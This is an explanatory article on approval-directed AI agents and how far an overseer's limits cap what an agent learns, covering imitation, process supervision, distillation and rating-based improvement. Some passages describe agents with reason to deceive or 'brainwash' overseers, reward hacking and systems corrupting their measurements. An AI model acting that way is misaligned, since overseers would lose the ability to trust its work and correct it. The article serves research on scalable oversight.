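# Does an Approval-Maximizing Agent Inherit Its Overseer's Incompetence Along with Its Values?

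## Approval-directed agents and the claim that the weaker party sets the limit

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate highest. The overseer, which supplies the ratings, is usually a person but can be a team, another model or a computer program. Approval here means the rating an overseer gives a proposed action before seeing its results. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, and its appeal is that it ties the agent closely to the overseer's judgement. The drawback is that an agent that does only what its overseer would rate highly may never do anything its overseer is too ignorant or too slow to appreciate, and people build capable machines partly to get good decisions they would not have reached themselves. Researchers disagree about how much of the overseer's incompetence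 the agent inherits along with the overseer's values.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the proposal in December 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, an essay now on the site Arbital. He imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the easiest version, Arthur asks a question-answering system how good Hugh would call the action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Hugh need not rate anything, since Arthur works from a prediction.

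A goal-directed agent, by contrast, has an objective, such as winning a game or raising a company's profits, and takes whatever action it expects to serve that objective best, whether or not anyone can see why the action works. The two designs often choose the same action, but they choose differently when an action's results don't match the overseer's opinion of it. This is true even if the agent's goal is to please the overseer. An agent whose goal is to collect good ratings from Hugh has a reason to deceive or change him if that would lead to better ratings. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, draws on an analysis by Abram Demski to explain why approval-direction should avoid this. The agent judges the plan "brainwash Hugh" by the opinion Hugh has of it now, before any brainwashing, and he rates it badly.

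Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, put the definition into symbols. Write $\delta(s,a)$ for the overseer's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$. The approval-directed agent chooses

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,a)].$$

An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error from rewards, maximises the present reward plus all the rewards it expects later. An approval-directed agent maximises only the present rating, because that rating already takes the action's long-run consequences into account. For their proofs, Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer knows the environment well enough to rate accurately, so that choosing the highest-rated action at every step also gives the best total result. Under that assumption the agent loses nothing by considering only the present rating, but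 it can do worse when the overseer's ratings are inaccurate.

Christiano argued that an approval-directed agent, Arthur, can decide only as well as the weaker of himself and his overseer, Hugh, because Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them. In chess, we would like Arthur to play good moves, but he would play moves that Hugh thinks are good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played its famous "Move 37" against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recall in *MONA* that top players took the move for a blunder and saw only after the game that it was brilliant. An approval-directed Go program overseen by those players would presumably have played a different move.

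Read strictly, the claim makes Arthur no better than Hugh, so Hugh gains only free time. Christiano thought the limit was looser, because Hugh has advantages when rating Arthur's choices that he lacks when playing chess. The rating is hypothetical, so Hugh can think for far longer than would be practical for a real decision, with powerful computers and a staff of assistants. He can also rate much smaller choices, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next, instead of Arthur's final move. Christiano expected that if Arthur made billions of such choices a second, each backed by hours of hypothetical thought, the whole system would be much smarter than Hugh. That is hard to reconcile with the minimum claim unless "Hugh's ability" means his ability to judge well under very favourable conditions, which is much greater than his ability to play chess. Christiano also expected overseers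 to grow stronger over time with help from the agents, an idea he later developed under the name amplification.

In a follow-up essay, *Act based agents*, he required only that the user be within striking distance of the AI system, not equal to it. It seemed fine to him if a person needed a few days to evaluate a decision that the system made in seconds. But he acknowledged the drawback that such agents have only as much foresight as their users.

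On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Christiano described a dilemma that this limit creates. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that the overseer can't understand. The overseer can accept the design and see whether the results are good, but that means giving up on approval and judging by outcomes. Or the overseer can refuse, and permanently rule out a large space of things the system could do. Byrnes sees the same difficulty for an agent inventing new nanotechnology. Its plans would contain concepts that mean nothing to the present overseer, so the overseer's competence and knowledge would severely limit the agent.

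### Why anyone would accept the limit

One reason to build an approval-directed agent is that approval is easier to define than a goal. Giving a very powerful agent a goal requires specifying which futures are good, and Christiano pointed out that this calls for an overseer who could, at least in principle, evaluate the entire future of the universe. The overseer of an approval-directed agent only has to rate the action at hand. Using approval also commits the designer to less, because an agent with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake, while an approval-directed agent will accept a correction whenever its overseer approves of one.

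The other reason is that approval-direction should, in Christiano's phrase, "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and evaluates proposals only superficially, the resulting agent behaves lackadaisically rather than energetically pursuing a distorted version of his values, and Hugh soon notices. If Arthur turns out smarter than Hugh expected, the surplus intelligence goes to waste, and Hugh can fix that by trial and error. A wrongly specified goal is more dangerous, because an agent pursuing it has reason to work against its users and to hide the problem from them.

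This seems right for lazy or distracted overseers. It is less convincing for an overseer who confidently overrates something, and one of the essay's own examples also fits it poorly. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur crosses. Arthur is reckless here rather than listless, and the cause is Hugh's scoring, since Hugh was perfectly informed about the bridge. Christiano proposed that Hugh reward the action that is best given what Arthur knows, or punish a wrong crossing far more heavily than needless caution, and probably do both.

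Christiano also granted that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent maximising approval might then take them. He proposed making the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed too. According to a comment by Christiano on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on alignment, was not persuaded that such designs are robust. So it is reasonable to expect the agent to fail gracefully when Hugh does not recognise good actions, but expecting the same when he overrates bad ones needs a separate argument.

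### The vocabulary, on one algebra problem

Developers can train an agent on an overseer's judgement in several ways, and the differences between them matter for what the agent inherits. A student can stand in for the agent and a tutor for the overseer. The student has to solve

$$(x+3)(2-x) = 4.$$

One student correctly solves $(x+3)(2-x) = 4$ by expanding it to $6 - x - x^2 = 4$, rearranging to $x^2 + x - 2 = 0$, and factorising to $(x-1)(x+2) = 0$, which gives $x = 1$ and $x = -2$. Another student wrongly believes that if two factors multiply to 4, one of them must equal 4, so they write $x + 3 = 4$ or $2 - x = 4$ and get the same answers by luck. If the right-hand side were 6, the false rule would give 3 and −4, but the correct answers would be 0 and −1.

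In imitation learning, the student practises writing what the tutor would have written, so the tutor's skill limits the student's. This limit is the imitation ceiling. An approval-directed student instead writes whatever the tutor would mark highest, which may be something the tutor would never have written.

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. The tutor compares the last line with an answer key, and both solutions earn full marks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such rewards as easy to produce at scale wherever an automatic check exists, but sparse, because they don't show which step caused a success or a failure. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, so the false rule loses marks on the first line. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) explains that it can pinpoint a bad step even in a solution that ends correctly. Uesato,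 Kushman and colleagues (2022) print such a solution from a language model in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model reached the correct answer, 12, using the statement that there are two days in a day.

No tutor can mark millions of solutions, so developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict the marks. An outcome reward model learns from final results. The one that Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained estimates after each line whether the solution will end at the right answer. Their process reward model learned from people's judgements of steps, and estimates whether the lines so far are correct. In training, every line from the student with the false rule would be labelled "correct" for the outcome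 model and "incorrect" for the process model.

Myopic training reinforces each action only by the feedback on that action, never by later rewards. It is often confused with process supervision, but the two are separate choices. A process reward usually adds up the marks for all the steps, so a student maximising the sum can still gain from writing a poor line now if it leads to better marks later. Myopic training removes that gain. It also means that foresight has to come from the tutor, as Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out in a post about the MONA method. For example, multiplying out the brackets can make an equation look worse at first. An ordinary reinforcement learner discovers that this step helps because correct answers follow it, whereas a myopic learner picks it up only if the tutor foresees that it will help and marks it well.

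Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward but that the designer would not want if they understood it. The false rule is a mild example when work is graded with an answer key. A tired tutor who mismarks lines at random adds noise, but a tutor who shares the student's false belief makes a systematic error, passing the bad line every time. A program that substitutes each proposed value of $x$ back into the equation is a sound checker, meaning that it never passes a wrong answer, and it doesn't need to evaluate the method.

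### Supervising process instead of outcomes

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun applied Christiano's idea to training machine learning systems in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They credit most of the thinking to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. They contrast building systems from steps people can understand, and supervising each step directly, with optimising systems end to end for a final result. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they trusted the plan and the parts, although nobody had watched a series of similar telescopes succeed.

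They make two arguments for process-based training. The first is that many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research, offer no outcomes to learn from, or offer them decades too late, so judging whether a step is sensible may be the only feedback available. The second is that where outcomes can be measured, a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. The link with Arthur and Hugh is plainest in their example of a business adviser, where a human supervisor does Hugh's job. Outcome-based training favours decisions that look good in hindsight because of their returns, while process-based training favours decisions that look good beforehand to the supervisor, who has AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly.

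Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that in vision and language, end-to-end systems had already beaten more structured ones. Readers of the post raised other objections. One doubted that people know the right process for most tasks, and another thought scarce human supervision would be more useful for specifying outcomes better. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, objected that each visible step is itself the outcome of hidden computation, so "process-based" can describe how people hope the system works more than how it was trained. He also distinguishes Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal, which he reads as relying on limits to that hidden computation, from a version that relies mainly on myopic training. In practice, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), conventional training is still largely dominated by models that judge only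 final answers.

One practical reason is that process supervision requires the overseer to know a lot. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues give the example of computer chip design. Anyone with measurements of power consumption and chip area can score a finished layout, but scoring the steps toward it takes detailed expert knowledge. An overseer without that knowledge can still supervise outcomes, but their ignorance would affect training based on process supervision or approval.

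### Three kinds of incompetence

In the claim that the weaker party sets the limit, "ability" covers several things an overseer might be unable to do, and whether the agent inherits the failing depends on which one it is.

An overseer may be unable to produce a good action, like the tutor who gets stuck when asked to solve the equation from scratch. This is the most common kind of incompetence, and in human life it is often harmless. Editors, for example, improve novels they could not have written.

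It is a more serious failing to be unable to recognise a good action when shown it. The tutor reads the line "$x + 3 = 4$ or $2 - x = 4$" and cannot tell that it does not follow. Likewise, the overseer of the particle accelerator can see both the design and the argument for it but cannot tell whether they are sound.

An overseer may also be unable to foresee where an action leads. Dividing both sides of the equation by $x + 3$ gives $2 - x = 4/(x+3)$. The step is valid because $x = -3$ is not a solution, and a tutor could confirm this without knowing whether the step brings the student closer to an answer. Similarly, the professionals watching Move 37 understood the rules and could have placed the same stone, but they could not foresee its value later in the game. After seeing how the game developed, they easily recognised the move as brilliant.

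## Copying the overseer: where the imitation ceiling holds and where it breaks

An overseer who can do the task has a simpler option than rating the agent's actions, which is to act as the demonstrator in imitation learning. Developers record what the demonstrator did in each situation, then adjust the agent to make those recorded actions as probable as possible. If the demonstrator took action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent would do the same, training maximises the average log-likelihood

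$$\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a \mid s)].$$

The average is highest when the agent gives every action the same probability as the demonstrator does. Suppose the algebra tutor solves equations correctly nine times out of ten and uses the false factor rule the tenth time. With enough recorded solutions, the best-scoring student also uses the false rule one time in ten. The formula doesn't take correctness into account, so a student who never used the false rule would score worse for giving no probability to lines the tutor wrote.

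A perfect copy is therefore as skilled as its demonstrator and makes the same mistakes. If the demonstrator can't produce good work, neither can the copy, whereas that inability matters little for an editor.

### Small errors in long tasks

Real copies are imperfect, and small imperfections can do far more harm than their size suggests. Suppose an agent learns to drive from recordings of a careful human, which almost never show the car halfway onto the verge. Once the agent drifts a little, it is in a situation that no demonstration covered, so it is more likely to err again.

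*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on an imitator's mistakes. If the agent errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the demonstrator visits, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the agent can err, and the other from the number of later steps that an error can affect. With an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 10 mistakes. If errors never led to further errors, the expected number would be 0.1.

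Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. Developers let the agent act, ask the demonstrator what they would have done in the situations the agent reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. If the demonstrator could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the agent's shortfall relative to the demonstrator grows only in proportion to $T$.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later proved that plain copying with the logarithmic objective above can also avoid the quadratic growth, provided that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and the agent applies one rule throughout the task. The proof also assumes that the agent can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't widen the gap between copy and demonstrator, measured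 as a share of the total reward.

### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 to 150 million tokens (word fragments), drawn largely from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

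About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers blind with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, the copies improved little or not at all as the imitation data grew, and sometimes got worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 17 before training and 10 after broad imitation, while ChatGPT scored 31. Narrow imitation, using about 6,000 ChatGPT examples of the same kind of question, raised the model's score to 22.

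The copies learned ChatGPT's style, and some of its caution, much more fully than its competence, and raters without expertise often didn't notice the gap. Where ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One copy's comparison of two learning algorithms had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. The copies also became less toxic, because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline certain requests.

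Gudibande and colleagues thought that a model gets its abilities mostly from its original training, and that a little imitation afterwards, on perhaps a thousandth as much data, only changes how it presents them.

### What later distillation changed

Training a model on a stronger model's output is called distillation, and since 2025 it has transferred much more than style. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they outperformed the small models that DeepSeek had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning. The samples contained long written-out reasoning, which gives a smaller model far more to copy than a finished answer does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that one of these distilled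 models gained new reasoning patterns, which let it solve problems beyond the range of the model it started from. Companies evidently find copying worthwhile. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek and two other laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The older pattern still appears. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned from the reasoning of three commercial models. Its score on grade-school word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH problems it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers alone. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares how much a model reasons about a problem with how long people take to solve it. The correlation was 0.64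 for R1 but only 0.34 for the students distilled from it, below the 0.53 of the base models they started from. The students seem to have copied the look of careful reasoning without R1's ability to reason more when a problem calls for it.

Many developers now use on-policy distillation, which applies the idea behind DAgger to language models. The student writes, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) used this method to compare how well skills and facts transfer. The facts were random tables of digits, which a model can only memorise, and the skill was combining the results of several table look-ups in a branching calculation. Students of a skilled teacher solved 79% of calculations with structures they had never met, compared with under 1% for students whose teacher had no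 extra skill. Students whose teacher had memorised extra tables answered only 13% of questions about those tables correctly. Factual transfer depends on how training measures the mismatch between student and teacher, and a different measure restored much of it.

The student's own ability also limits what it can learn from a teacher. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), distillation made small models' single attempts more reliable, but mainly on problems they could already solve with many attempts. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strongest teacher was the least effective, apparently because its reasoning was too far from what the student could follow. Both results fit the claim that the weaker party sets the limit, but here that is the agent.

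Some students nevertheless outperform their teachers. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model to copy a larger model that succeeded at 68.9% of simulated household tasks. The student's success rate rose from 16.5% to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% as copying continued. They argue that copying corrects the student's weak decisions but also undoes good decisions that the teacher would not have made, and that these two processes run at different speeds.

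Their simplest model has a task with two decisions, both of which must be right. The teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it succeeds about 69% of the time. The student starts out getting one right 99% of the time and the other only 10%, so it succeeds about 10% of the time. If copying improves the weak decision first, the student's success rate briefly reaches $0.99 \times 0.83 \approx 82\%$. Further copying then lowers its accuracy on the strong decision to 83%, and its success rate to the teacher's 69%. In this model, the student ends up at the imitation ceiling but can temporarily exceed it while learning to copy.

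Zhong and colleagues preserved the gain by switching off the teacher's correction wherever a choice the teacher disfavoured had been part of a successful attempt. Their students finished up to 20 points above their teachers. This method requires a record of which attempts succeeded, which a pure copier doesn't have. With another modified method, from *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1%, compared with 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. Ordinary distillation left the same student below the teacher. Students can also outperform their teachers in weak-to-strong training, where a capable model learns from a less capable one's labels.

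### Many weak players, one stronger copy

A copy can beat its demonstrators even without a record of which actions succeeded, if there are several demonstrators and they make different mistakes. Suppose three chess players each find the better of two moves 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$, so a copy that plays the majority's move is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such players, it would be right about 98% of the time. If the players all went wrong in the same positions, following the majority would not help.

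An agent that learns from all three players' games learns what share of them chose each move in each position. If it picks moves at random in those proportions, it is right 60% of the time, no better than any one player. If it always plays the move most of them chose, it is right 64.8% of the time. Developers control this with a setting called the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses in the proportions it has learned, and near 0 it almost always chooses the most likely move.

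Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved both halves of this. If a model samples in the learned proportions, its expected score is the average of its demonstrators' scores,

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

and an average can't exceed the best of the scores that go into it. At a low enough temperature the copy in effect takes a majority vote, and it beats the best demonstrator whenever the vote does.

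Zhang and colleagues then trained three chess models on human games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only from players rated up to a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the moves and result of each game, but no rules, board or ratings. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, while the model with a cap of 1500 didn't exceed its cap.

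Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player who blunders at random, but the errors that separate a 1500 player from a 2000 player are shared by players at the 1500 level rather than random. Consistent with this, they found less variety of moves in the stronger players' games. They could measure variety only in positions that occur often, mostly early or late in a game, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

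The improvement at low temperature came mostly from a few positions, as one would expect if the vote was removing occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model found solutions human experts could not. Voting can also reject such solutions, as a vote among the professionals watching AlphaGo would have rejected Move 37.

A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025), trained language models on the writings of simulated experts about an invented world. When each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and made their own errors about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. This is the majority vote again, which works because the errors are spread over many different answers, leaving the correct answer as the most common one.

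A vote fails when experts share misconceptions, but a model that imitates them can still do well if they write mostly about what they know. With enough such experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only a tenth or a hundredth of the facts. Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, but no expert knew both. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

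Most of these gains require data from many people. Sampling at low temperature can remove a single overseer's random mistakes, but if the overseer consistently holds a false belief, the data contains no other person's judgments to outweigh it.

### Predicting authors and matching them

Yudkowsky has a more general argument against the ceiling. A language model learns by predicting text, and predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. An author can easily multiply the primes 89 and 97 and write "8633 = 89 × 97", but a model that has seen only "8633 =" must find the factors. Similarly, a model predicting the results section of a scientific paper would have to work out what the author simply observed. A model that predicts many authors well must also recognise who is writing and which mistakes they tend to make. So a model can keep improving at prediction long after it has matched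 the best author in its training data.

That seems right, but it is more a point about the task than about any particular model. Christiano replied with the example of a rock paper scissors game in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but an agent that wins a third of its games hasn't shown that it can do so. Another reply was that, for a predictor with limited capacity, the most efficient way to reproduce a person's systematic errors is often to go through the same faulty steps.

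A model that is more skilled than the people it imitates may not show it. Skill at factoring would be visible, because the model has to output the factors to predict the text, so a model that does this well can also factor numbers for a user. But in chess, a model might need to recognise the best move to tell which players will miss it, and it would then play the mistake it predicts. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays a person's errors without being as error-prone as they are. The chess models in *Transcendence* may be a small example. They were trained only to predict the next piece of the transcript, yet their internal representations distinguished won positions from lost ones, and at a temperature of 1 they still assigned probability to blunders.

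By this argument, a predictor can work out more than the people who wrote its training text, but when asked to continue as they would, it still mostly does no better than they did. Getting it to do better takes something besides copying. One reply to Yudkowsky suggested starting a chess transcript with the statement that White wins, so that the most likely continuation is winning play. A chess model can also learn from an engine's move ratings instead of players' moves. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, without human demonstrations of reasoning because it thought they would leave performance "inherently capped" (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model was rewarded only for correct final answers and for following a fixed format, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

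### When an exact copy is impossible

People accept the ceiling because copying looks safe. In his Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano points out that an agent that does only what its user would do won't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the user would. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation against six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, including ones by Yudkowsky and by Christiano.

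Christiano thought some obvious objections to copying were weaker than they look. If the user is bad at the task, the agent can copy a user who has help from another AI system, which raises the ceiling to what the two can do together. If the user has information that the agent lacks, the agent can use the information it has to predict what the user would do.

He took more seriously the problem that humans and machines have different abilities. An agent often can't match its demonstrator exactly, and the nearest thing to a copy may then be useless. In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. On the log-likelihood from the start of this section, the robot's score is

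$$0.95 \log \pi(\text{fast stack}) + 0.05 \log \pi(\text{collapse}).$$

The robot can't stack quickly, so it can't improve the first term. It can improve the second, which is highest when the pile collapses every time. Stacking slowly adds nothing to either term because the person never does it, so the robot scores best by reproducing only the person's failures. Foster and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the agent can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly.

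The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which they would never do themselves. So copying can't guarantee that an agent will do only what its user would do, and the user wouldn't want that guarantee. Christiano's fallback was maximisation, for instance by having someone rate how well each action achieves the intended behaviour and training the robot to get high ratings. A rater could give a slow, successful stack the highest rating. But Christiano remained interested in repairing direct imitation because he expected maximisation to cause other problems.

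## Choosing what the overseer rates highest: how an agent can beat its overseer

Rating actions is easier for an overseer than demonstrating them, because a rater only has to tell better actions from worse ones. Suppose Hugh always drives home by the motorway out of habit. A copy of Hugh would take the motorway too, even if sampled at low temperature, because Hugh makes the same choice every time. But if someone asked Hugh how long the journey would take if he started along the river road and drove as usual from there, he might realise it would be ten minutes shorter. An agent that acts on his ratings would then take the river road.

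### Why following good ratings can't make things worse

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and ends with a score from 0 to 1, such as the chance of success. Let $V_H(s)$ be the expected score if Hugh finishes the task alone from situation $s$. Let $Q_H(s,a)$ be the expected score if the agent, Arthur, takes action $a$ in $s$ and Hugh then finishes the task. If Arthur always takes the action with the highest $Q_H$, he does at least as well on average as Hugh would alone.

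To prove this, imagine a series of runs in which Arthur takes the first $k$ steps and Hugh takes the rest, and let $J_k$ be the expected score. Then $J_0$ is Hugh's score alone and $J_T$ is Arthur's. The runs for $k-1$ and $k$ are the same up to step $k$, where Hugh acts in one and Arthur in the other, and Hugh finishes both. So the difference between them is

$$J_k - J_{k-1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q_H(s_k,a) - V_H(s_k)\right],$$

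averaged over the situations $s_k$ that Arthur reaches at step $k$. $V_H$ is just the $Q_H$ of the action Hugh would take, or an average if he doesn't always take the same one, so it can't be more than the highest $Q_H$. Every difference is therefore zero or more, and adding them up gives $J_T \ge J_0$.

This is a version of the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) proves the step-by-step identity for any two ways of acting. Farquhar and colleagues apply the theorem to approval in an appendix to *MONA*, where they describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement on an expert and choosing by the expert's approval as a "1-step" improvement. If the ratings instead reflect how well a perfect player would finish the job, the agent becomes a perfect player too. They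 call this result an existence proof because it depends on very high-quality ratings.

The improvement can be large even though Arthur looks only one step ahead. Suppose a task has ten steps, one wrong action ruins it, and Hugh acts correctly 90% of the time at each step. Alone, he succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. When he rates the correct first action, he should give it only $0.9^9$, or about 39%, because he expects to slip up later. But a wrong action gets 0, so Arthur chooses correctly, and he does so again at every later step. He always succeeds, although no early rating was anywhere near 1. The ratings only had to put the actions in the right order. (These slips are random, so a low-temperature copy would avoid them as well, but it would not have found the river road.)

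Arthur will also pass over some good actions. In chess, a sacrifice might win only if the next five moves are exact. If Hugh would get any of them wrong, $Q_H$ for the sacrifice is low and Arthur declines it, even if Arthur could have found all five himself. Farquhar and colleagues consider this way of giving approval one of the safest, but probably too conservative, because the overseer has to be able to complete a whole plan before approving its first step. They would usually prefer the overseer to predict how useful an action is if the agent also takes the later steps, since evaluating a plan is easier than devising and executing it. This lets Arthur play the sacrifice if Hugh can see why it works. But the proof above no longer applies directly, because Hugh is now rating play he couldn't have produced.

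### Learning from what the expert could still rescue

Ross and Bagnell turned the argument into a training method called AggreVaTe, an extension of DAgger. The agent performs the task up to a random moment and tries an action, then an expert takes over and finishes. The agent trains on the total penalty from that moment on and learns to choose actions with low penalties. The penalty can come from finishing the run or from the expert's estimate. Only the estimate counts as approval, since a finished run shows the action's actual consequences.

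They illustrate the difference from copying with a car driving near a cliff. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, so an agent may learn to drive straight off the cliff, because after that the expert just keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy. An agent that learns from costs avoids the edge, because nobody can rescue the car once it has gone over.

The method has a weakness when the expert is much better than the agent. Suppose two roads lead to the destination, a short one with a cliff on either side and a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the short road, so the agent's estimates favour it. If the agent can't drive it without falling off, it would do better on the long road, but it never learns to take it. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that Arthur can always carry out the highest-rated action. As with the chess sacrifice, the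 ratings describe what would happen if the overseer took over, but the agent will be the one to continue. Ross and Bagnell's second algorithm lets the current agent finish each run instead of the expert, but then the agent learns from the results of its own play rather than from the overseer's judgement.

### When the ratings are slightly wrong

No real overseer knows $Q_H$ exactly. Suppose that Hugh's rating $R(s,a)$ is never more than $e$ away from it. Let $\hat a$ be the action he rates highest and $a^*$ the one that really is best. Then

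$$Q_H(s,\hat a) \;\ge\; R(s,\hat a) - e \;\ge\; R(s,a^*) - e \;\ge\; Q_H(s,a^*) - 2e.$$

In the worst case Hugh overrates the chosen action by $e$ and underrates the best one by $e$, so Arthur loses at most $2e$ per step compared with choosing perfectly. Putting this into the earlier sum gives

$$J_T - J_0 \;\ge\; \sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q_H(s_k,a) - V_H(s_k)\right] - 2eT.$$

The sum on the right measures how far Hugh's own actions fall short of the best ones available, while the last term depends only on how badly he judges actions. If Hugh's actions are already the best available, the sum is zero, and Arthur can do worse than him by at most $2eT$. With $e = 0.01$ and $T = 10$, that is 0.2, so if Hugh succeeds 70% of the time, Arthur succeeds at least 50% of the time. If Hugh's actions instead fall short of the best by an average of 0.03 per step, the sum is 0.3, and Arthur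 beats him by at least 0.1.

This is a worst case, and usually the errors won't all point the wrong way. But the guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer. Over 100 steps, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 2, which is uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1. Hugh would have to be accurate to within 0.001 to lower the bound to 0.2. Still, the worst-case loss grows only in proportion to $T$, whereas for plain copying it grows with $T^2$.

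*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies how such errors build up when a model's step-by-step ratings guide a language model's writing. It proposes letting the language model backtrack by occasionally erasing words it has already produced, and it proves guarantees for this method with imperfect ratings. Backtracking lets an agent recover from some rating mistakes, but it suits drafts and proofs better than driving, where steps are harder to undo.

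### Choosing among many attempts

In many systems, the overseer sees only finished answers and passes or rejects each one, while the agent keeps trying until one passes. The overseer doesn't need to be able to produce an answer itself, but its mistakes in judging limit what the agent can achieve, however long the agent keeps trying.

Suppose that a share $p$ of the agent's answers are right, and that the overseer passes right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. By Bayes' rule, an answer that has passed is right with probability

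$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose the overseer passes 90% of right answers ($t = 0.9$) and 10% of wrong ones ($f = 0.1$), and the agent is right 20% of the time ($p = 0.2$). Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are right, and 180 of those pass. The other 800 are wrong, and 80 of those pass. So 180 of the 260 passed answers are right, or about 69%, far better than the agent's 20% alone, and the overseer may not have been able to solve the problem at all. On a harder problem, with $p = 0.02$, 18 right answers pass along with 98 wrong ones, so only about 16% of passed answers are right.

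Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one passes, but it doesn't make a passed answer more likely to be right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise states that, with unlimited resampling, accuracy converges to the share of accepted answers that are correct. Lowering $f$ does raise that share, and greatly so on hard problems.

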